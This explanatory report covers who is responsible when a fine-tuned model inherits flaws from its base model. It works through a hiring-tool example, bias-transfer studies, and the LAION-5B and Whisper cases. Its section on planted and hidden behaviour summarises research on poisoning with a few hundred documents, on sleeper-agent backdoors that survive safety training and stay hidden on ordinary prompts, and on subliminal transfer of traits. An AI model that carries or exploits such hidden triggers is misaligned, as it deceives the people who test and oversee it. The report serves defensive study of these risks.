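# Who is responsible for flaws that a fine-tuned AI model inherits from its base model

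## Who is in the chain, and what is an inherited flaw?

An inherited flaw is a defect in a base model that remains in a model or product somebody else builds from it. A base model, also called a pretrained model or foundation model, is an AI model that one organisation trains on broad data and others then adapt. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset suited to a particular task. Most AI products are now made this way, largely because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

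Suppose a small recruitment software firm downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on past job applications, and sells it to employers as a tool for ranking applicants. The base model scores CVs from some groups lower than equally good CVs from others, and so does the ranking tool. The firm did not introduce this behaviour and may not know about it, and the company that trained the base model may not know that the firm exists.

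### How a model is trained and adapted

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight or parameter, and the recruitment firm's model has 70 billion of these. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large dataset through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that an engineer can work out what an ordinary script will do by reading it, but cannot infer a trained model's behaviour just by inspecting its weights. An outsider also cannot rebuild the model and compare, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

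Fine-tuning continues training from the finished base model. The downstream developer (the organisation doing the adapting) may update every weight, or may freeze the base model and train a small add-on called an adapter. In the adapter case, the product still contains the unaltered base model, and the adapter works properly only with the exact version the developer trained it on. Developers can also derive one model from another by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, or by merging, which combines the weights of several models without any new training. A merged model can inherit from all of the models it combines.

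### Downloading a model and renting one

A downstream developer's options for dealing with a flaw depend a good deal on how it gets the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The recruitment firm's model is open-weight. One attraction of such a model is privacy, since CVs are sensitive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists local use, where sensitive data must stay on particular premises, among the benefits of open weights.

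Open weights seldom come with the training data. According to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025), developers without that data may struggle to address biases or errors in a model's outputs. The firm can measure how its model treats any CV, but it will have much more trouble finding out which training texts led to that treatment.

Alternatively, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers pay to send text to the model through a programming interface, or API. Some providers also sell fine-tuning this way. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this arrangement as co-creation, in which the provider supplies the model and computing infrastructure and the downstream firm supplies data and knowledge of its field. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) compares the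 adaptation methods that each kind of access permits, which differ greatly.

| | Downloaded weights | Rented, with fine-tuning | Rented, prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the downstream developer can inspect | Weights, architecture and full output probabilities, but rarely the training data | Outputs, sometimes with the model's scores for individual text units | Outputs |
| What it can change | The whole model, by any method | Whatever the provider exposes, such as an adapter | The wording of its prompts |
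| Who can withdraw or replace the model | Each holder of a copy, for that copy only | The provider | The provider |

The bottom row matters most for repair. The developer of a closed model can patch it or pull it from distribution. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies of an open-weight model that are already in circulation. A corrected version helps only the people who hear of it and switch.

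Customers who rent a model have the opposite problem. The provider can replace the model without asking them, which can bring a repair or a new flaw, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that the customer often has no earlier version to go back to. They cite GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers on a well-known test fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Its provider had published no record of what it had changed.

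### The parties

The dataset maker, who gathers the text or images, is at the top of the chain, and flaws can start in the data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. The image generator Stable Diffusion was built on this dataset, as were the many models derived from it, and nobody could list them all.

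The upstream developer trains the base model and releases it. A model hub such as Hugging Face stores the files for others to download, while a cloud host runs models on customers' behalf. The downstream developer is next in the chain, and in the example this is the recruitment firm. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work, here the employer with a vacancy. The affected person is the applicant, who has probably dealt only with the employer.

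Real chains are more complicated than this list. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers and used automated searches to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations and includes loops as well as linear chains. One company often holds several roles; OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The map is densest around the big providers and omits private deals, so it tends to miss small firms that quietly download a model.

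### Four duties

The question "who is responsible?" combines at least four others: who has to find the flaw, who has to disclose it and to whom, who has to repair it, and who has to pay for the harm. The answers can differ, so a deployer may have to pay for the harm without being responsible for repairing the flaw.

In the hiring example, the ability to notice a flaw, the ability to correct it and legal liability for it can fall to different parties. The employer can best see who gets shortlisted, but sees a pattern only after many decisions. The recruitment firm can test its tool before selling it, and could perhaps retrain it. The upstream developer is most likely to have the pretraining data and may be able to correct the base model for every later user, but it has never seen the firm's product and cannot change the copy inside it. Each party has to tell those further down the chain about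 known limits and report problems to those further up. The law might make one party compensate the rejected applicant for a flaw that another introduced and a third should have caught.

Brown (2023) makes much the same point about capacity in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer on UK regulation. The small businesses that sell to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. They need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a channel for reporting problems to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them. Without such channels, each party can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the problem. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, warns that no one may take responsibility because the parties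 differ in incentives, awareness and control. It assigns fifteen measures to model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers, under the headings prevent, detect and respond, but none of them concerns compensation.

### Learned flaws and defects of the file

Most of the flaws at issue are learned, meaning they are stored in the model's weights. They include bias, fabrication (stating invented things as fact), a tendency to write insecure code, and censorship, where the model refuses or slants its answers on certain subjects. They also include backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

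A model file can also be dangerous in itself, because some formats for storing weights can carry executable code. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face held malicious code that would run on any machine that loaded them. This problem is serious but familiar. Security staff can scan the file or require a format that holds only numbers, and the argument over who should have done so resembles the argument over any infected download.

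Learned flaws are hard to handle that way. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The model file has valid credentials, and its hash, a short code that identifies a file's exact contents, matches the one the developer published. Retraining on clean machines would give different weights even without an attack, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. The real dispute over who has which duties is about learned flaws, which are the subject of the rest of this report.

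Even deciding whether a model has such a flaw can be difficult, as it is in hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of CVs that were identical apart from the name and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant race gap or a gap in favour of Black-sounding names. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model the same size as the one in the example, had no significant race gap and favoured women by 0.53 points.

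*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Llama model differently, by altering real CVs to suggest a candidate's race and having the model score them. From an original average of 4.76, scores fell by about 0.35 for CVs altered to suggest Asian or Black candidates and by 0.30 for those altered to suggest White candidates. The paper reports a marked bias against Asian and Black candidates, but the difference between groups is small, and most of the drop seems to come from altering the CV at all.

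Other tests show larger effects. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, left names out and varied only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies in 4,100 CVs written for the Singapore job market. Across 18 models, CVs with Chinese and Caucasian markers tended to rank highest and those with Indian and Malay markers lowest, although the job-related content was identical. Neither a model's family nor its size predicted how biased it was. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested the wording of job adverts across six open-weight models and found that assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates.

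Whether a base model marks some groups down depends on the model, the group and the test. The recruitment firm could run the paired-name test, find no bias against any racial group, and still sell a tool that penalises applicants who list Tamil among their languages. It also could not safely assume that any bias runs in the direction it expects.

### The supply chain as a graph

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents these dependencies as a directed graph. Each point is a component, either a model or a dataset, and an arrow from one component to another means that somebody used the first to make the second. A model's parents are the components with arrows leading directly to it, and its ancestors are all the components from which a path of arrows leads to it. The recruitment tool has two parents, the base model and the firm's file of past applications. The pretraining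 data is an ancestor two steps back.

Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, where a faulty one is hard to pick out. Different combinations of upstream steps could have produced a final model with the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not identify the steps. If the tool marks women down, the cause might be the base model, the firm's own records of whom employers used to hire, or both. Running the same test on the untouched base model would help, provided the firm can still get that version. This mixing is a serious obstacle to assigning the cost of the harm.

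Inherited flaws are harder to detect when they involve distant ancestors. A developer usually knows a model's parents and perhaps its grandparents, but it can't see interactions among ancestors further back. For example, the firm might buy extra CVs from a supplier who collected them from the same web pages used in pretraining. The finished model could then be overconfident about applicants who resemble that overlap, and the firm would have no reason to check. Loops can also go unnoticed, as when text from downstream products ends up in the training data of the next base model. Records of ancestry are of limited help. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that existing maps rely on manual curation or on incomplete documents such as model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models.

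Even when each company in a chain explains its own model's output, the combined explanation can be wrong. Hopkins and colleagues studied a hiring tool assembled from several companies' services, in which the last company combines the explanations for the applicant. They proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the number of links. In simulations with small artificial networks, explanations from longer and wider chains pointed applicants in the wrong direction and led them to change more than necessary. The result applies when the companies cannot probe one another's models. A firm with the weights on its own machines can query the whole system directly, so it avoids this problem, but an employer who rents the tool may not.

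The graph also lets us define loss of control precisely. Hopkins and colleagues call control "dispersed" when someone upstream could make a change that the downstream developer could not undo by adjusting its own step. How often this happens has to be determined by experiment, and their tests on image classifiers suggest that upstream choices limit what fine-tuning can achieve even when fine-tuning can reverse them. Where control is dispersed in this sense, the recruitment firm cannot fix the flaw with more fine-tuning and would have to start again with a different base model.

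## Which flaws survive fine-tuning?

Whether the recruitment firm can train away an inherited flaw depends on the flaw and on how the firm fine-tunes. Researchers have studied social bias the longest, and their findings conflict. Some found that a base model's bias passes almost unchanged into the models built on it, while others found that the fine-tuning data affects bias far more than the base model does.

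### Early experiments on social bias

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear classifier to explain why a bias can survive fine-tuning. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. Let x be the features of one training example, y its correct label (0 or 1) and w the weights. Each training step changes w by a multiple of (σ(w·x) − y)x, where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The part in brackets is a single number, the error, so every change to w lies along one of the fine-tuning examples. When there are fewer examples than features, some directions are at right angles to all the examples, and fine-tuning doesn't change the weights in those directions. For instance, if none of the firm's past applications mentions Tamil, the weight on Tamil stays the same. Large neural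 networks are not linear, so this shows how a bias could persist but doesn't prove that it will.

Salman and colleagues then tested real image classifiers. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, trained a base model on the result, and fine-tuned it on other datasets that contained no squares. Adding a square to a new picture still made the fine-tuned model misclassify it. The effect was weaker when they fine-tuned every layer than when they froze all but the last. They also tried fine-tuning data in which the square appeared equally often on every kind of object. This removed the bias when all the layers could change, but not when most were frozen.

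Biases that nobody planted also carried over. Models trained on ImageNet associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. After these models were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball category, adding a yellow disc to a picture still skewed their predictions. The disc did not affect models trained only on CIFAR-10.

A year later Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They built a deliberately biased base model by training it to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it to recognise eleven attributes in photographs of celebrities, using 1,024 images for each. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the model detected an attribute that was not there. The biased base produced no more bias than neutral ones on seven attributes. It produced more on the other four, but the difference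 shrank as they added data, disappearing at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

They could also offset the bias by changing the mix of fine-tuning images. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in one training set, a model fine-tuned on it from a publicly available base had a false-positive gap of 0.46. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 0.27, while the accuracy measure stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 0.05 and accuracy fell to 0.85. In another test, the base model was trained mostly on photographs taken in richer countries, and after fine-tuning it scored 8.4% on household objects from around the world. Increasing the share of globally varied pictures among its 128 fine-tuning images from 10% to 20% raised the score to 21.7%. A base model trained on more varied pictures scored 13.1% after fine-tuning on the original mix.

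Wang and Russakovsky, who always retrained the whole network, attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. The yellow square result from Salman and colleagues' earlier work fits that explanation.

Debiasing a base language model may not make the fine-tuned model less biased. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and, separately, to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model's bias by adding random noise to the model, applying a debiasing algorithm, or using a version with no pretraining at all. The finished occupation classifier was about as biased in every case. Even after debiasing, it was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that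 used "he" as from one that used "she".

The fine-tuning data explained far more of this bias than the base model did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of correct classifications for "she" to those for "he" was 6.5% higher. A change in the base model's bias as large as the one the debiasing algorithm had achieved for nurses was associated with a difference of only 0.5% in that ratio. In the toxicity task, the base model explained more of the bias than it did for occupations, but still less than the fine-tuning data did.

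A recruitment firm could train its model on a file of past applicants perfectly balanced by gender and still get biased results. When Steed and colleagues used equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed. These counts are only a rough indicator of what the model learns from, because it also learns from all the other words that surround a person of either gender.

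An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), found that reducing bias upstream does help. It covered four tasks, including the two that Steed and colleagues later used. The results probably differ because the 2020 experiments put the base model through an extra round of fine-tuning with bias reduction as one of its objectives, whereas the 2022 debiasing algorithm adjusted only the model's numerical representations of text. Steed and colleagues regard the two results as compatible, because in both cases a round of fine-tuning changed the bias.

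Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning can undo fairness that an upstream developer has built into a base model. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. The sensitive attribute was the background, which a fair classifier should ignore even though water birds usually appear against water. They trained the base models with unfairness penalties of varying strength, then applied separate penalties during fine-tuning. The stronger the upstream penalty, the more accuracy the downstream developer had to give up for a given level of fairness. The choice of fairness rule also mattered more upstream than downstream. The paper gives a possible explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. If the fine-tuned model can only reweight features that the base model has already learned, undoing the upstream rule takes large weights, while satisfying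 the downstream developer's own rule may require small ones.

### Current language models

More recent experiments on language models mostly find strong inheritance, although the numbers need careful reading. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, the general fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. In each of 3,160 test sentences, the model had to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they recorded how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Across occupations, the biases before and after tuning correlated at 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B, where 1 would be a perfect match.

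The average size of the bias fell from 41% to 34% for Mistral and from 31% to 29% for Falcon. A correlation near 1 means only that the occupations keep their relative positions. The paper also notes that the correlation does not establish cause.

Most of their paper concerns prompting, the only way some customers can adjust a model they rent. The pattern of gender bias also carried over under prompting, with correlations of at least 0.94 in the four models they tested. A few prompts helped a good deal, and one cut the average bias of Llama 3 8B from about 27% to under 6%. But the same prompt left the correlation at 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon, so customers can't assume a fix for one model will work on another.

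Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer to isolating the cause. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset each model's developers had used, then fine-tuned both models on both datasets. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which set the order of the data and other random elements of training. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Most of these biases are faults of reasoning, but the list also includes stereotyping.

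Models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even the base model leaves much of the variation unexplained. Grouping by base model also fit better for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

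An inherited flaw can be hard to trace to its source. In these results, both base models scored close to zero on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is. After fine-tuning on its usual data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most versions of OLMo still scored negative and most versions of T5 positive. The base model seems to have determined the direction of a bias that became visible only after fine-tuning. The recruitment firm might therefore test the base model before fine-tuning, find no bias, and wrongly blame its own data. A single training run can also mislead, because some biases were near zero with one random seed and much higher with another.

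Fine-tuning can also make a bias worse. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) gave models 90,000 prompts in which a named person disclosed a gender identity, and counted how often the continuation was negative. They followed four base models through supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and preference tuning, where it learns from people's choices between answers. The preference data was meant to make the models helpful and harmless.

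| Base model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The figures show how many percentage points more often the continuation was negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for people with binary identities. The four base models ranged from about 4 to 15 points, and after both kinds of tuning all were between 13 and 16. Ovalle and colleagues present this as harm that persists from the base model and grows. The gap grew most in the model that started with the least bias, which also suggests that much of the final bias came from the fine-tuning. A downstream developer who saw only the finished Llama 13B could easily misjudge who was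 responsible for its bias.

Debiasing a model does not necessarily change which social categories show the most bias. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In two of these models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, every debiasing method lowered the average bias, but the ranking of social categories stayed largely the same as in the base model. Age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability showed the most bias.

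### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about language models arises because "bias transfers" can refer to either the amount of bias or its pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the pattern survived fine-tuning while the amount fell a little, and the diffusion models behaved similarly. A rejected applicant cares about the amount, but the pattern is better evidence of where the bias came from.

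Whether a flaw appears to survive also depends on the choice of test. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies of language models found little transfer partly because they used one test for the base model and another for the finished model. Steed and colleagues, for example, checked which pronouns RoBERTa preferred in short template sentences, then how accurately the fine-tuned model classified biographies. A weak link between the two results could mean that the bias had gone, or that the tests measured different things.

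Frozen layers explain part of the conflict between findings on image models, but probably less of the conflict on language models. Itzhak and colleagues used adapters but found the same pattern in models whose developers had updated every weight. The task may matter more. Wang and Russakovsky trained their classifiers on images correctly labeled with the attribute to be predicted, whereas instruction tuning covers thousands of topics and few of its examples bear on any particular stereotype.

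The firm's case falls between the older classifier experiments and the four recent studies, because the firm would be fine-tuning a current language model for a narrow task, which none of the recent studies did. The older experiments suggest that good data could considerably reduce the bias in its tool. The recent studies suggest that, after fine-tuning, it makes sense to first check the groups that the base model treated worst.

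### Planted and hidden behaviour

A backdoor is different because the firm's ordinary data will almost never contain its trigger. Fine-tuning would then be unlikely to disturb the backdoor, by the argument from linear classifiers.

Planting a flaw in a base model takes few documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports joint work by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean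 text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

These results suggest that large models are no harder to poison than small ones, at least up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Earlier work had assumed they would be harder to poison because an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data. Gibberish is also a simple and conspicuous behaviour, and a subtler one might need more documents.

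A downstream developer most needs to know whether later training removes the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor weakened slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents, but with only three cases, they declined to draw a general rule.

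The best-known evidence that flaws persist comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to write insecure code when a trigger was present, then put them through safety training. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the behaviour persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration it became slightly more frequent, though this may have been noise.

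In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor was added after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers a case more relevant to inheritance, in which the behaviour enters during pretraining and the model then goes through complete, clean later training. In one of two designs, the behaviour survived in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The other design produced a much weaker effect. The researchers scored each model over 32 attempts per prompt, which makes survival easier to detect than a single attempt would. On a standard set of ordinary prompts, the poisoned models showed the behaviour in 0.0% of samples, so a developer who tested only normal use would have missed it.

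Narrow fine-tuning, like the recruitment firm's, only partly removes inherited flaws. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a planted behaviour still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the planted behaviour.

A deliberate clean-up works better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that doesn't require knowing the original trigger. The defender first trains a second, known backdoor into the model, then trains the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears. This is meant to remove the unknown backdoor along with the known one. The team ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, set up as an agent with tools such as email and banking.

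The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the backdoor survived, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new behaviour. After the second step, the original behaviour occurred less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The first step erased only about 36% of backdoors planted in groups. The researchers still found traces of the original trigger being recognised inside one cleaned model, though the model no longer acted on it.

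These are good results for a defence, but the researchers knew what they had planted and could check whether it was gone. A firm that only suspects a backdoor cannot check this. To use the defence, it also needs the model's weights, or at least a fine-tuning service flexible enough for the procedure, and someone who knows how to carry it out.

Hidden traits can also pass through training data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, they told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The numbers contained no reference to cats, yet the student sometimes said cats were its favourite animal. The effect occurs between models that share a base. Cloud and colleagues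 found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a widely used type of adapter. If that is right, updating every weight might avoid the effect. The explanation is hard to check on the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The risk for the recruitment firm would come from synthetic data. Firms that are short of real CVs may generate artificial ones, and another version of the model they are already fine-tuning is a convenient way to do it. Reading the CVs would not reveal a trait passed on in this way. But the experiments used odd preferences, so they don't show whether a bias against a group of applicants would pass on as easily.

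Models built from the same base can also share vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, so a vulnerability found in one is a reason to check the others.

### Protections that fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can also remove properties the upstream developer wanted to keep. In the bird experiment, Hopkins and colleagues found that it could reverse upstream fairness, and they cite other work where it reversed unlearning, a procedure that trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In such cases, the base model may have been sound when its developer released it, and fine-tuning introduced the flaw in the product.

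This makes it harder to say who is responsible. Suppose the upstream developer trained its model to refuse to guess an applicant's religion, and the recruitment firm's fine-tuning unintentionally weakened that refusal. The firm caused the change, but it may not have known that the model had been trained to refuse or that fine-tuning could easily undo this. The developer's test results would not help much, since they describe the model before fine-tuning.

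In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering unwanted material out of the pretraining data held up better than fixes applied later. This may be because later fixes mostly suppress what a model has already learned, and further training can undo the suppression. A model that never saw the material has nothing to recover, although someone could still teach it the material from scratch. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so only the base model's developer can do it, and it cannot help with models that have already been released.

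Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can usually control only the components it manages. The last column of the table covers this technical ability, not whether a party has a duty to act.

| Type of flaw | Does it survive fine-tuning? | Who is technically able to remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of social bias | It varies. Suitable data can reduce it, and general tuning sometimes increases it. | The downstream developer, for its own product. The upstream developer can reduce it for later users, but fine-tuning may undo the work. |
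| Pattern of bias across groups or occupations | Usually, in recent language models. | Mainly the upstream developer. Prompts and debiasing help in some models. |
| Faults of reasoning, such as belief bias | The direction often follows the base model, even when the base shows no visible bias. | Probably the upstream developer, by changing pretraining. |
| Backdoor | Often, at least in part. Clean training weakens some backdoors slowly. | The upstream developer, by retraining on clean data. A downstream developer with the weights can attempt a clean-up but cannot easily confirm that it worked. |
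| Hidden trait passed on through generated data | Sometimes, between models that share a base. | The downstream developer, by retraining without that data. |
| Weakness to misuse | Models with the same base can share it. | The upstream developer, in new versions. Downstream developers can add safeguards around the model. |
| Loss of an upstream safeguard | Fine-tuning itself can cause this one. | The downstream developer, by testing again and restoring the safeguard. The upstream developer can make some protections more durable by filtering pretraining data. |

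## Who found and fixed the flaws in documented cases?

A party that could technically remove a flaw may never learn of it, or may leave the repair to someone else. In a few public cases, we can trace a flaw, or at least a base model, into other people's products. These cases involve abusive images in a training dataset, a speech model that makes up text, a language model with built-in censorship, and companies that built on Chinese models, possibly without their customers' knowledge.

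### Abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset

LAION, a non-profit organisation, publishes datasets and models for machine learning research. Each entry in its LAION-5B dataset pairs a caption with a link to an image. The Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, counting only those that outside organisations confirmed. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances.

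The researchers could check the dataset because LAION had made it public. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, hundreds of the images were known abuse material. Child-protection groups keep digital fingerprints of such images, so a researcher can search for matches without looking at the pictures. Outsiders could not run this search on a dataset that a developer keeps private.

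Fortune (2023) reports that the observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities, and that they gave the original links to law enforcement. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset the day before the findings came out. It said that its datasets contained only links, not images, and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. But anyone who trains an image model on the dataset has to download the images behind the links, and the filters had missed some illegal ones.

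Repairing the dataset took eight months. LAION (2024) used lists of links and image fingerprints from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Stanford researchers to clean the dataset, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION removed 2,236 links. People who hold copies of the old dataset can compare them with the new one and delete the entries that are missing from it. Matching against lists finds only material that somebody has already catalogued, and LAION had earlier acknowledged that it could not guarantee the removal of everything illegal.

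Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it, the best known of which was the open-weight Stable Diffusion 1.5. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's improvements and wanted the models that could still produce abuse images to be withdrawn next. Runway, which had released version 1.5, took it off Hugging Face in the same week as LAION's announcement, describing this as the planned retirement of a research model it no longer maintained. Other users soon put a copy back on the site.

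There is direct evidence that the abuse images were in the training data, but their effect on the models is inferred. Fortune notes that researchers had previously believed image generators produced abusive pictures by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. A model trained on the cleaned dataset might still be able to do that. To measure the effect of the abuse images, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.

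The suspected images made up only about one in 1.8 million entries. They could still have done harm, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in a much larger body of text. But the comparison is loose, because those documents were written to teach a language model one behaviour.

The children in the images were harmed most, and they had no dealings with anyone who made the dataset or the models. LAION and child-protection groups cleaned the dataset. Developers who had built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had to decide for themselves whether to switch to another model.

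### Whisper and invented speech

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released with open weights, is usually accurate but sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues measured this using more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), 38% of these invented passages were harmful in themselves, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. That means about four clips in every thousand produced a harmful invention.

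This rate is worrying for a hospital, though it would be low for a person dictating a shopping list. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity. People with aphasia often pause while searching for a word, so the flaw is likely to affect them more than most speakers.

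Nabla, which sells note-taking software to doctors, fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper on medical language and built its product on the result. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using the tool. OpenAI had recommended against using Whisper in high-risk domains in its model card, but could not enforce the advice because the model's weights were open.

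Nabla told the news agency that it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. Its tool erased the original audio, which the company said was for data safety. A doctor who doubted a line in the transcript therefore had no recording to check and would have to rely on memory.

The evidence that Nabla's product inherited the flaw is indirect. Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper itself, and Nabla's fine-tuning could have made invented text rarer or more common in consultations. Nabla's statement makes inheritance plausible but includes no rate. If invented text did get through, it would have left patients with false entries in their records and clinicians with the work of catching them.

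Whisper's flaw could also spread through distillation, because a smaller model trained on Whisper's transcripts could learn to imitate its inventions along with its correct transcriptions. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained their models this way. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily learn all the inventions. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) mentions a finding that Distil-Whisper is less prone than the original to inventing text on long recordings. Someone who uses a descendant of Whisper would therefore have to test that particular model.

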